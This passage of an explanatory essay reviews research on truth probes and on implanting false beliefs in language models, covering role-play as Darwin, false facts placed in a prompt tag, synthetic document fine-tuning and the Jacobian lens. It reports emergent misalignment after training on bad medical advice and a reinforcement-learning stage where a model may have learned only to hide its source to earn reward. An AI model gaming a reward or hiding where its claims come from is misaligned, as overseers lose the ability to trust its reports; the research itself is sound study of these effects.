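| On the topic, after the story | −1 | +1 | +1 | b + d − a | Almost unchanged |

A story lowers the reading by 2a, so a must be small if the story hardly changes the reading. Opposite day requires d to be less than a + b, and the conversations require it to be more than b − a. With b at 0.5 and a at 0.05, d would have to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. One fixed mixture could meet these conditions, but only by coincidence.

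More likely, the weights depend on the frame, or "the expected answer" covers two different things. On opposite day, the model gives a wrong answer because a rule requires it. In the chakras conversation, the expected answer is what the speaker would sincerely say. Training on opposite-day prompts may have taught the probe to ignore answers required by a rule but not answers that the speaker would sincerely give. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the margins come from different sets of questions.

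The fiction result is some evidence that the model, like a competent reader, answers questions about reality from reality. The user asked the questions after the story had ended, and the story had little effect on the probe's reading. None of the questions were about what is true inside the story, so the result doesn't show how the model represents that. To test it, the user could also ask, for example, "In the story, does anybody live inside the sun?" and the same question beginning "In reality". If the probe scored "Yes" above "No" for the first and "No" above "Yes" for the second, its reading would follow whichever world the question is about. If it scored "No" higher both times, it would track only the real world, and any representation of what is true in the story would have to lie along another direction.

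## Role-play as Darwin: saying what a character believes

Charles Darwin would have accepted that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space, so a model playing Darwin should say that it does. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black tested whether a model's truth reading for such a claim rises when it plays the character.

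What a character believes can differ from what is true in context. Darwin lived in our world and was wrong about the aether, so a competent reader can speak as Darwin and repeat his claim about it without treating the claim as true, even within the pretence.

### Two kinds of falsehood

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses historical figures because, as the researchers explain in an online summary, scholars know a good deal about what people believed in 1882, while nobody really knows what a fictional character like Voldemort takes to be true. The researchers sorted statements by whether each is true today and whether the character would have endorsed it.

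| | Darwin would endorse | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The label for the continents is the least secure, since Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift decades after Darwin's death.

The table repeats the two-by-two test, with c now standing for what the character believes. The claims about the aether and the Sun are both false in the real world, so subtracting one reading from the other removes truth in the world, as it does for pairs of claims about one fictional world. The main comparison is therefore between falsehoods the character believed and falsehoods the character would have rejected. Both sets cover the same topics, so any tendency of the probe to score sentences about physics higher than sentences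 about history shouldn't affect the result.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each character. The 15 main characters are ten historical figures, including Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote statements for ten fictional characters, such as C-3PO, who believes that "The Force binds the galaxy together", but they left these characters out of the main results.

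### Ways of putting a model in character

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated the main ones on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. They induced each character in four ways:

- A prompt describes the character. Darwin's prompt places him in Victorian England, makes him modest and cautious, and rules out any knowledge of DNA.
- Up to 32 short questions and answers about the character's life come before the test, without the character's name.
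- Simple fine-tuning trains the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training, an existing method, goes deeper. It starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description to its own usual ones, and then trains it on descriptions of itself written in character.

When asked for its name, birthplace and similar details, Llama answered in character every time with the character's prompt alone and 98.4% of the time after simple fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also had the prompt during the tests. Given 32 questions and answers, Llama answered in character only half the time, because it reliably took on famous characters but never took on some obscure ones.

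The truth probes are logistic regressions trained on 800 true and 800 false simple factual statements. To score a claim, the researchers put it in a user message and applied the probes at its last word, where the model doesn't have to assert or judge anything.

### Marked down, but by less

Putting the model in character lowered every kind of reading, including those for plain truths. At layer 30 of Llama, the prompt lowered the probe's raw score by 0.91 for falsehoods the character believed, by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected, and by 2.38 for simple facts that people in any era would accept. Such a general drop tells us little about any particular claim, so the researchers measured a protection gap:

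gap = (change for believed falsehoods) − (change for rejected falsehoods)

In this case the gap is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. At layer 56, the layer used for the main results, the gap was 0.86 with the prompt, 0.93 after simple fine-tuning, 0.46 with 32 questions and answers, and 0.56 after Open Character Training. It was positive for all 15 characters with the first three methods and for 14 with Open Character Training.

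The gap of 0.9 is in the probe's raw units, which makes its size hard to judge. Sturgeon and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After simple fine-tuning, falsehoods the character believed scored 0.43, slightly closer to false than to true, and truths the character would have accepted scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, so they must have already scored about 0.38 before it.

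The model's behaviour also suggests that it is only weakly committed to the false beliefs it voices in character. In a test adapted from work on implanted beliefs, the model asserts a claim in character and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the aether, saying the matter was beyond his competence. Llama models with simple fine-tuning defended 14.2% of the falsehoods their character would have believed, compared with 0.5% of those the character would have rejected and 64.9% of truths the character would have accepted. Backing down is partly in character, since the prompt describes Darwin as modest. But modesty would apply to natural selection as well, so it can't explain why the models defended truths far more often.

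### Training that goes deeper

For comparison, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. After this training, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions. The table compares the three kinds of training on Llama, using the rescaled readings.

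| Training | Rise in truth reading | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures in the first column are not strictly comparable. The 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The 0.12 is a protection gap measured at layer 30, and the gap at layer 56 is 0.20. Open Character Training also lowered the readings of modern truths that the character's era would have rejected, which none of the lighter methods did significantly. The trained Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

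The size of these shifts depends on the probe. Fine-tuning can rotate a model's truth direction, so the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. They also scored the same models with the original probe, a check that Jayabahu recommends for any comparison of this kind. The misaligned Llama's reading for denials of atrocities rises with both probes, by 0.29 with its own and 0.48 with the original. For Open Character Training, the gap at layer 56 is 0.20 with the new probe, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction rescaled using the trained model's own true and false statements. The gap is positive in all three cases, but its size is very uncertain.

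Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment changes a model's worldview, while simple fine-tuning only points the model to a character it already contains. Their evidence is that the truth direction rotated a lot in the misaligned Llama (a cosine of 0.58 with the original) and barely after simple fine-tuning (0.97). But they measured the first cosine at layer 56 and the second at layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 after simple fine-tuning and 0.40 after Open Character Training, so Open Character Training rotated the direction more than misalignment did.

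The behavioural tests have a different weakness, in that much of what they detect is stubbornness. The misaligned models defended false claims on every topic, including harmless ones where their truth readings had barely moved. The essay *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing a believer. If so, Open Character Training may only have made the model more stubborn in playing Darwin.

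It would help to test the trained models without the character's prompt. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on texts saying that "Qwen3" believes something false. The model acted on the false claim only when its prompt called it Qwen3. If Darwin's beliefs also disappeared without his prompt, even the deeper training would have taught the model about a character without changing what it represents as true in the world.

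### Plausibility and chat

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a sentence is instead of whether the model believes it. The falsehoods a character believed are usually more plausible than the ones the character would have rejected. But the probe gave both kinds nearly the same score when there was no character, so it can't just be tracking general plausibility. It could still be tracking how likely a sentence is in context, because a sentence about the aether becomes more likely once the text has introduced a Victorian naturalist.

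A second limit is that they trained the probes on raw text and applied them to chat messages. They checked the transfer by putting ordinary true and false statements in chat format. The probe ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 in Qwen, but it was at chance in Llama's layers 24 to 30, so the main results use layer 56. But several supporting results for Llama come from layer 30, including the findings that lighter methods leave modern truths alone and that models more often defend claims with higher readings.

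The same doubt applies to the controls, whose figures also appear to come from layer 30. In Llama, 32 questions and answers about the right character gave a gap of 0.88, facts about other characters gave 0.67, and encyclopedia facts on subjects such as Antarctica gave about 0.35. In Qwen, only the right character produced a positive gap. The evidence that the effect depends on the particular character is therefore good for Qwen but weaker for Llama.

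### Why the conversations reversed the reading

Asking Llama to role-play as Darwin shifted its truth readings slightly, while replaying a conversation about chakras to Gemma pushed its readings for true answers below those for false ones. The two experiments differ in at least five ways.

| | Historical characters | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the reading | Last word of a statement in the user's message | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply |
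| Subject | Superseded science and history | Chakras, the model's own consciousness |
| Training of the probe | Plain statements | Yes-or-no questions, some of them on opposite day |
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Context | A description, or up to 32 short exchanges about a life | A conversation in which the chatbot makes the claims itself |

The position could matter a great deal, because part of a reading depends on the expected answer. That part drops out for a statement in a user's message, which has no expected answer, but at "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply it can outweigh the facts. Sturgeon and colleagues report that putting the statements in the model's own turn did not significantly change their results, but they give no figures.

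Experiments by von Klinski and colleagues make some of these explanations less likely. Their repaired probe read the activations at the end of the model's own replies, and their characters included a Ptolemaic astronomer and a phlogiston chemist, both similar to the Victorian Darwin. When true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the probe's AUROC for the five historical characters was between 0.87 and 0.98 on Gemma 3 27B and higher on Llama. So neither using Gemma nor reading from the model's own turn is enough to reverse a truth reading.

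Their results also show how much a probe's performance can depend on where it is read. One of the older probes they tested resembles the one used for Darwin, since it was trained on raw statements and read at the last word. On Llama's answers in and out of character, its AUROC was only 0.628. Reading it at the marker that closes the message raised this to 0.900. The older probe used layer 18, so the figures don't carry over directly to layer 56, but a small shift in a reading may mean that the probe is insensitive at that position.

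The topic probably contributes too. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. But Gemma's knowledge of chakras was shaky from the start, which may have made those readings easier to reverse.

Length alone seems an unlikely cause, because 32 questions and answers also make a long context. But those exchanges covered matters such as the character's life, and nobody in them argued for the claims under test. In the chakras conversation, the chatbot made the claims over several turns and under the model's own name, whereas a model playing Darwin is openly speaking as someone else. The small effect of the science-fiction stories on Gemma fits the idea that this difference matters, since the stories were also openly fictional.

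### An experiment to separate the causes

Experimenters could separate these causes by testing the same claims in several contexts. They would give Gemma 3 27B a short Darwin prompt, a ten-turn conversation in which Darwin argues for the aether, and the same ten turns with the chatbot arguing under its own name. After each, they would ask whether light needs a medium to travel through, along with other questions that have clear answers, and record the activations for both the true and the false reply. They would also record activations for the same claims as statements in a user's message, score all the activations with all three groups' probes, and repeat the procedure with claims about chakras and with Llama.

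| Cause of the difference | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Position | After the same conversation, the reading reverses at "Yes" and "No" but not at the user's statement |
| Training of the probe | The probes disagree about the same activations |
| Subject | Readings reverse for chakras but not for the aether, in matching contexts |
| Model | Readings reverse in Gemma but not in Llama |
| Length | Readings for the aether reverse after ten turns as Darwin but not after the short prompt |
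| Realism | Readings for the aether reverse when the chatbot argues under its own name but not when it argues as Darwin |

The experimenters should run every combination, because some causes may only work together. For example, a long conversation might reverse the reading for chakras but not for the aether. In that case, changing one feature of the Darwin prompt at a time would never produce a reversal.

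## A false fact placed in the prompt: following it while registering it as false

The prompt that put Llama in character specified whose beliefs to voice, but a prompt can also contain a false claim with no character or story around it. If the model then repeats the claim, it may have accepted it, or it may only be going along with the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in Qwen3-8B.

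Researchers put a false fact inside a tag labelled "facts" in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's first message. One such fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The user's questions depend on the fact without repeating it. For example, the user asks which national capital in North America has the highest altitude.

### What the unmodified model does

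On a set of 80 false facts, the unmodified Qwen3-8B followed the false fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without citing the prompt as the source in only 8% of all responses. On other questions, which required the model to use the fact in a task, a chain of causes or a rough estimate, the responses that followed the fact almost always cited the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that treats the supplied fact as its own knowledge, so they count an answer that refers to "the provided facts" as a failure. Their belief rate is the share of answers that follow the fact without naming the source. By "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true. By the standard of a competent reader, the answers they reject are rather good, because they use the premise and keep it marked as a premise. Refusing to follow the fact is also reasonable, since the tag contains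 no instruction to suppose that New York is in Canada.

### From an activation to a list of words

Answers alone can't show whether a model that follows a fact also represents it as false, so Sutradhar and Roger looked inside the model with the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The Jacobian lens translates a middle layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates, while the logit lens treats them as if they were already in those coordinates.

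1. Take the residual stream at some position in a middle layer and change it very slightly. The final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones change too, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes by how much.
2. Average these matrices over many positions and many texts. This leaves the effect that a vector in that layer usually has, whatever the particular text.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average matrix. The result estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer.
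4. Apply the model's usual final step and list the words with the highest scores.

With **h** for the activation at layer ℓ, t for its position and t′ for the same position or a later one, the average matrix is

**J** = average of ∂**h**(final layer, t′) / ∂**h**(layer ℓ, t)

Suppose vectors have two entries, and the final step scores "false" by the first entry and "Paris" by the second. For an activation of (1, 3), the logit lens ranks "Paris" first. But suppose the later layers usually swap the two entries and halve the one that was originally first. Then **J** turns (1, 3) into (3, 0.5), and the Jacobian lens ranks "false" first.

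Sutradhar and Roger fitted their lens on 24 short texts, far fewer than the thousand that the lens's developers used. At each layer and position, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words were on a list of words for falsity. The list had 15 English words, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese words, because Qwen's activations also produce Chinese. The falsity readout is the average of this count. For example, it would be 0.5 if one of the top ten words were on the list half the time and none were otherwise.

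### The unmodified model registers the falsehood

The cleanest measurement is at the end of the tag, where the model has processed the whole fact but no question. Averaged over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36, the unmodified model's readout was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. Sutradhar and Roger also tested simple false statements from an older dataset. The readout was 1.74 when the statement was alone in the system prompt and 1.46 when it was in the tag, so labeling these statements as facts reduced the readout by only about a sixth.

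They also averaged the readout over the words of a response, and it was again well above the level with no supplied fact. This result is harder to interpret because the unmodified model seldom presents the false fact as its own knowledge, so they ran it on responses that a fine-tuned model had written. It was therefore processing confident claims that it would probably not have made, and its readout may partly reflect a clash with the response. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the word "BUT" surfaced in the lens when the researchers started a model's reply with something against its preferences. The reading at the end of the tag avoids this problem because no response exists yet.

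Even so, neither measurement shows the unmodified model following a false fact in its own responses while registering it as false. The 30% of responses that followed the fact might mostly involve plausible claims, such as a wrong founding year for a company, that the model did not register as false. Comparing the readouts for facts the model followed with those for facts it rejected would settle this.

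In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English, 25 falsehoods in five phrasings each. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. In 25 of those 29 cases, the Jacobian lens still ranked the true answer among its top ten words in at least one layer from 19 to 29. Removing the direction for the false word from the activations in these layers corrected 11 of the 25 answers, while removing a random direction corrected none.

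Most of the errors (18) came from one phrasing that takes the falsehood for granted and asks about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" A model that replies with London's population may have ignored the false premise without accepting it. The word "Paris" could also appear just because the question mentions France. So the result shows that the true answer was available inside the model, but not that the model represented the premise as false.

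### Training a model to accept the tag

Sutradhar and Roger then tried to make a model treat whatever appears in the tag as known. They built on synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that take a false fact for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. This normally produces a separate model for each false fact. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained a single model on documents about many facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it. At test time, the tag holds a fact the model never saw in training.

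A model trained only on the documents also asserted the false facts when the tag was absent. To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the unmodified model's answers. They also included some documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that something false follows.

On simple questions about unseen facts, the reported belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The first figure may not be comparable with the other two. An appendix gives about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000 for answers that do not cite the prompt, so the 0.65 and 0.86 appear to include answers that do. The 0.09 appears to exclude answers that cite the prompt, since the unmodified model followed the fact 30% of the time in the other test.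 The rise is still large if only answers without a citation are counted.

The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the model less often followed the supplied fact without citing it, about 16% of the time after training on 100 facts and 60% after 4,000. Model size also mattered. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and newer model, followed the supplied fact about 90% of the time after the same kind of training, but at most 20% of the time without naming the source. It had learned to follow the tagged text more than to treat it as its own knowledge.

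The falsity readout of the trained Qwen3-8B changed almost completely. The table gives readouts from the end of the tag. The tag held a false fact for every model, including those trained on a single fact.

| Model | False fact in the tag | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Any of the test facts | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | The one it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | One that another model was trained on | 0.324 |
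| Trained on documents about many facts, each in the tag | One it was not trained on | 0.013 |

For true facts in the tag, the last model's readout was 0.010, so by this measure the model hardly distinguishes a supplied falsehood from a supplied truth. When the simple false statements were in the system prompt without the tag, the trained models' readouts were 0.31 to 0.34, but inside the tag they fell to between 0.00 and 0.01. Training had stopped false statements inside the tag from bringing up words for falsehood. It had also lowered the readout without the tag, to about a fifth of the unmodified model's 1.74.

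### What a low count leaves open

The readout counts words, which can be missing for several reasons. For example, training may have changed the model's internal coordinates so that the old lens no longer fits. Sutradhar and Roger ruled this out by fitting a new lens to each trained model and getting the same results.

A harder problem is that the lens measures an expectation over the words a model will produce, mostly in the near future, according to the mathematical analysis in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026). An editing step removed hedges and any allusion to the true fact from the training documents, so a model trained on them learns not to expect "false" or "wrong" soon after the tag. The lens's readout would then fall even if some other part of the model's activations still recorded that the fact contradicts its stored knowledge.

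The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, a limit its developers describe as a "bag of concepts". If "wrong" appears after a tag about Canada's capital, the list doesn't show whether the fact, the user or the model's planned reply is wrong. The word list is also broad, since it includes "confusion" and "misunderstanding".

If the readout tracked belief, a model should also be more likely to defend facts with a low readout. Sutradhar and Roger tested this on 80 facts by having a user object twice to the model's claim. The comparison between models came out as expected, with the unmodified model still asserting the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. But within the trained model, the readout for a fact did not predict whether the model would keep asserting it (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one).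 This may be partly because nearly all the trained model's readouts were close to zero, so they varied too little to show a correlation.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag. Another language model judged each response, including the written reasoning, and rewarded it only if it treated the fact as true and never mentioned the source. Afterwards, the model held on to the fact in 55% of the conversations with objections, and its readout did predict which facts it held (correlation −0.37).

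But the reward was nearly the same as the belief rate, so a higher belief rate after this stage is weak evidence of a deeper belief. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned not to mention the tag without any change in what it takes to be true. One failed run shows that the belief rate can be a very poor measure of belief. The learning rate was too high, and the model wrote almost no reasoning on any response yet reached a belief rate of 1.0. The falsity readout is more trustworthy here than the belief rate because it was not part of the reward. It isn't fully independent, though, since training a model to act as if a fact is true may also reduce its use of words such as "incorrect".

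When the tag gives New York as Canada's capital, it would help to check whether "Ottawa" still appears in the lens's output for the trained model, as Davide and Collovà found true answers in Minerva. If so, the stored fact would still be active beside the supplied one. If not, the model might have replaced the fact for the length of the prompt, or it might just not be about to mention Ottawa.

### Three tests of how deep a belief goes

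The idea that beliefs can vary in depth comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested three properties.

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim when the question is about something else. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
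- Robustness is whether the claim survives pressure. They told the model to answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
- The third property is whether the model's activations represent the claim as they do real knowledge, which they tested with truth probes.

To test prompting, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, then used the one that worked best. On most kinds of fact, the prompted model used the false claim in tasks and indirect questions about as readily as a model trained on synthetic documents did. Under pressure, the prompted model often gave up the claim, while the document-trained model mostly defended it, unless the claim contradicted something as basic as the law of gravity.

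A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still return to the stored fact. The prompt's claim also has an identifiable source that the model can set aside. Training on documents that state the false fact does change the weights, and afterwards nothing in the context marks the claim as supplied. This also explains why a model that abandons a prompt's claim under scrutiny need not be defective. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model to answer according to what it "actually" believed, which is close to asking "but where is Paris really?" in the middle of a thought experiment. They also tried explicitly instructing the model to pretend that the false fact was true. Much as with a convincing false prompt, the model maintained the false fact well on direct questions but badly once they told it to scrutinise its answers.

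*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between putting text in the prompt and training on it. The documents told a made-up story, such as Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres, with repeated warnings that it was false. When the documents were in the prompt, models recognised the story as false. After training on the same documents, they answered questions as if it had happened. For one large Qwen model, the average belief rate rose from 2.5% to 88.6%.

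The third test is less clear. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge questions. After both prompting and document training, these probes scored the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. This seems to conflict with the falsity readout, which shows the unmodified Qwen3-8B registering a false fact in its prompt as false. The models and prompts differ, and a persuasive page may lead a model to represent a claim as true when a single sentence does not. But the probes also read activations at the answer to a question, and a persuasive system prompt makes the false answer the expected one. Because the probes were trained on ordinary questions, they could be following the expected answer, as the original probe did on opposite day. The scores of the Darwin probes, which read a claim in the user's message, moved far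 less.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the implanted claims. They failed to detect only the most plausible of the claims implanted through training on documents, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. The probes partly picked up a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that a model may store some implanted facts a little like suppositions. They also picked up how unusual a text seems, and synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than normal web pages. A probe could therefore separate implanted falsehoods from true statements by the style of the training text, and Slocum and colleagues warn that this separation does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods.

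### Real or fictional

Training a model on confident accounts of things that never happened might also blur its general sense of what exists. Sutradhar and Roger checked this with a test from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. The prompt asks whether something is real or fictional and starts the answer with "It is". From the probabilities of the next word they computed

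p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

and averaged it over several wordings. The score for a model is the average p of 24 real things minus the average p of 24 fictional ones, matched by type, so that a fictional river is paired with a real river. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. They ran the test once with famous fiction, such as Hogwarts and the Death Star, and once with names made up for the purpose, such as the mineral orrenite.

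| Model | Gap, famous fiction | Gap, made-up names | Average p of the made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained on documents about many facts, each in the tag | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The figures for one fact are averages over 25 models, each trained on a different fact. In every model, the average p of the real things stayed close to the unmodified model's, so the gap narrowed because the models began to accept things that don't exist. This change was much smaller for famous fiction. A model's training data includes plenty of text that marks Hogwarts as fictional but none about orrenite. Dies and colleagues likewise found that lists of invented cities unsettled models' answers more than lists of cities from fiction.

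The tagged training probably did less damage because the tag showed the model when strange claims apply. Nutter and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-14B models to show hidden behaviours, using documents that mention invented companies and products. One model trained on unlabelled documents gave fictional things an average p of 51.7% and made-up things 58.8%. When a fixed label preceded every training document, these fell to 25.7% and 27.7%. The ordinary questions that Sutradhar and Roger mixed into training may also have helped, since they taught the model to answer as before when no fact was supplied.

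The test shows how a model treats names when no tag is present. It doesn't show how the trained model would classify orrenite if a fact about it were in the tag, which is where the falsity readout vanished. The test also relies on the model's next word, and activations can give different results. When Nutter and colleagues applied truth probes to statements that these things exist, document training again narrowed the gap between real and made-up things, from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. The next-word test had shown the model becoming too ready to accept invented things, but the probe mostly showed it becoming less sure of real ones. The average for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%.
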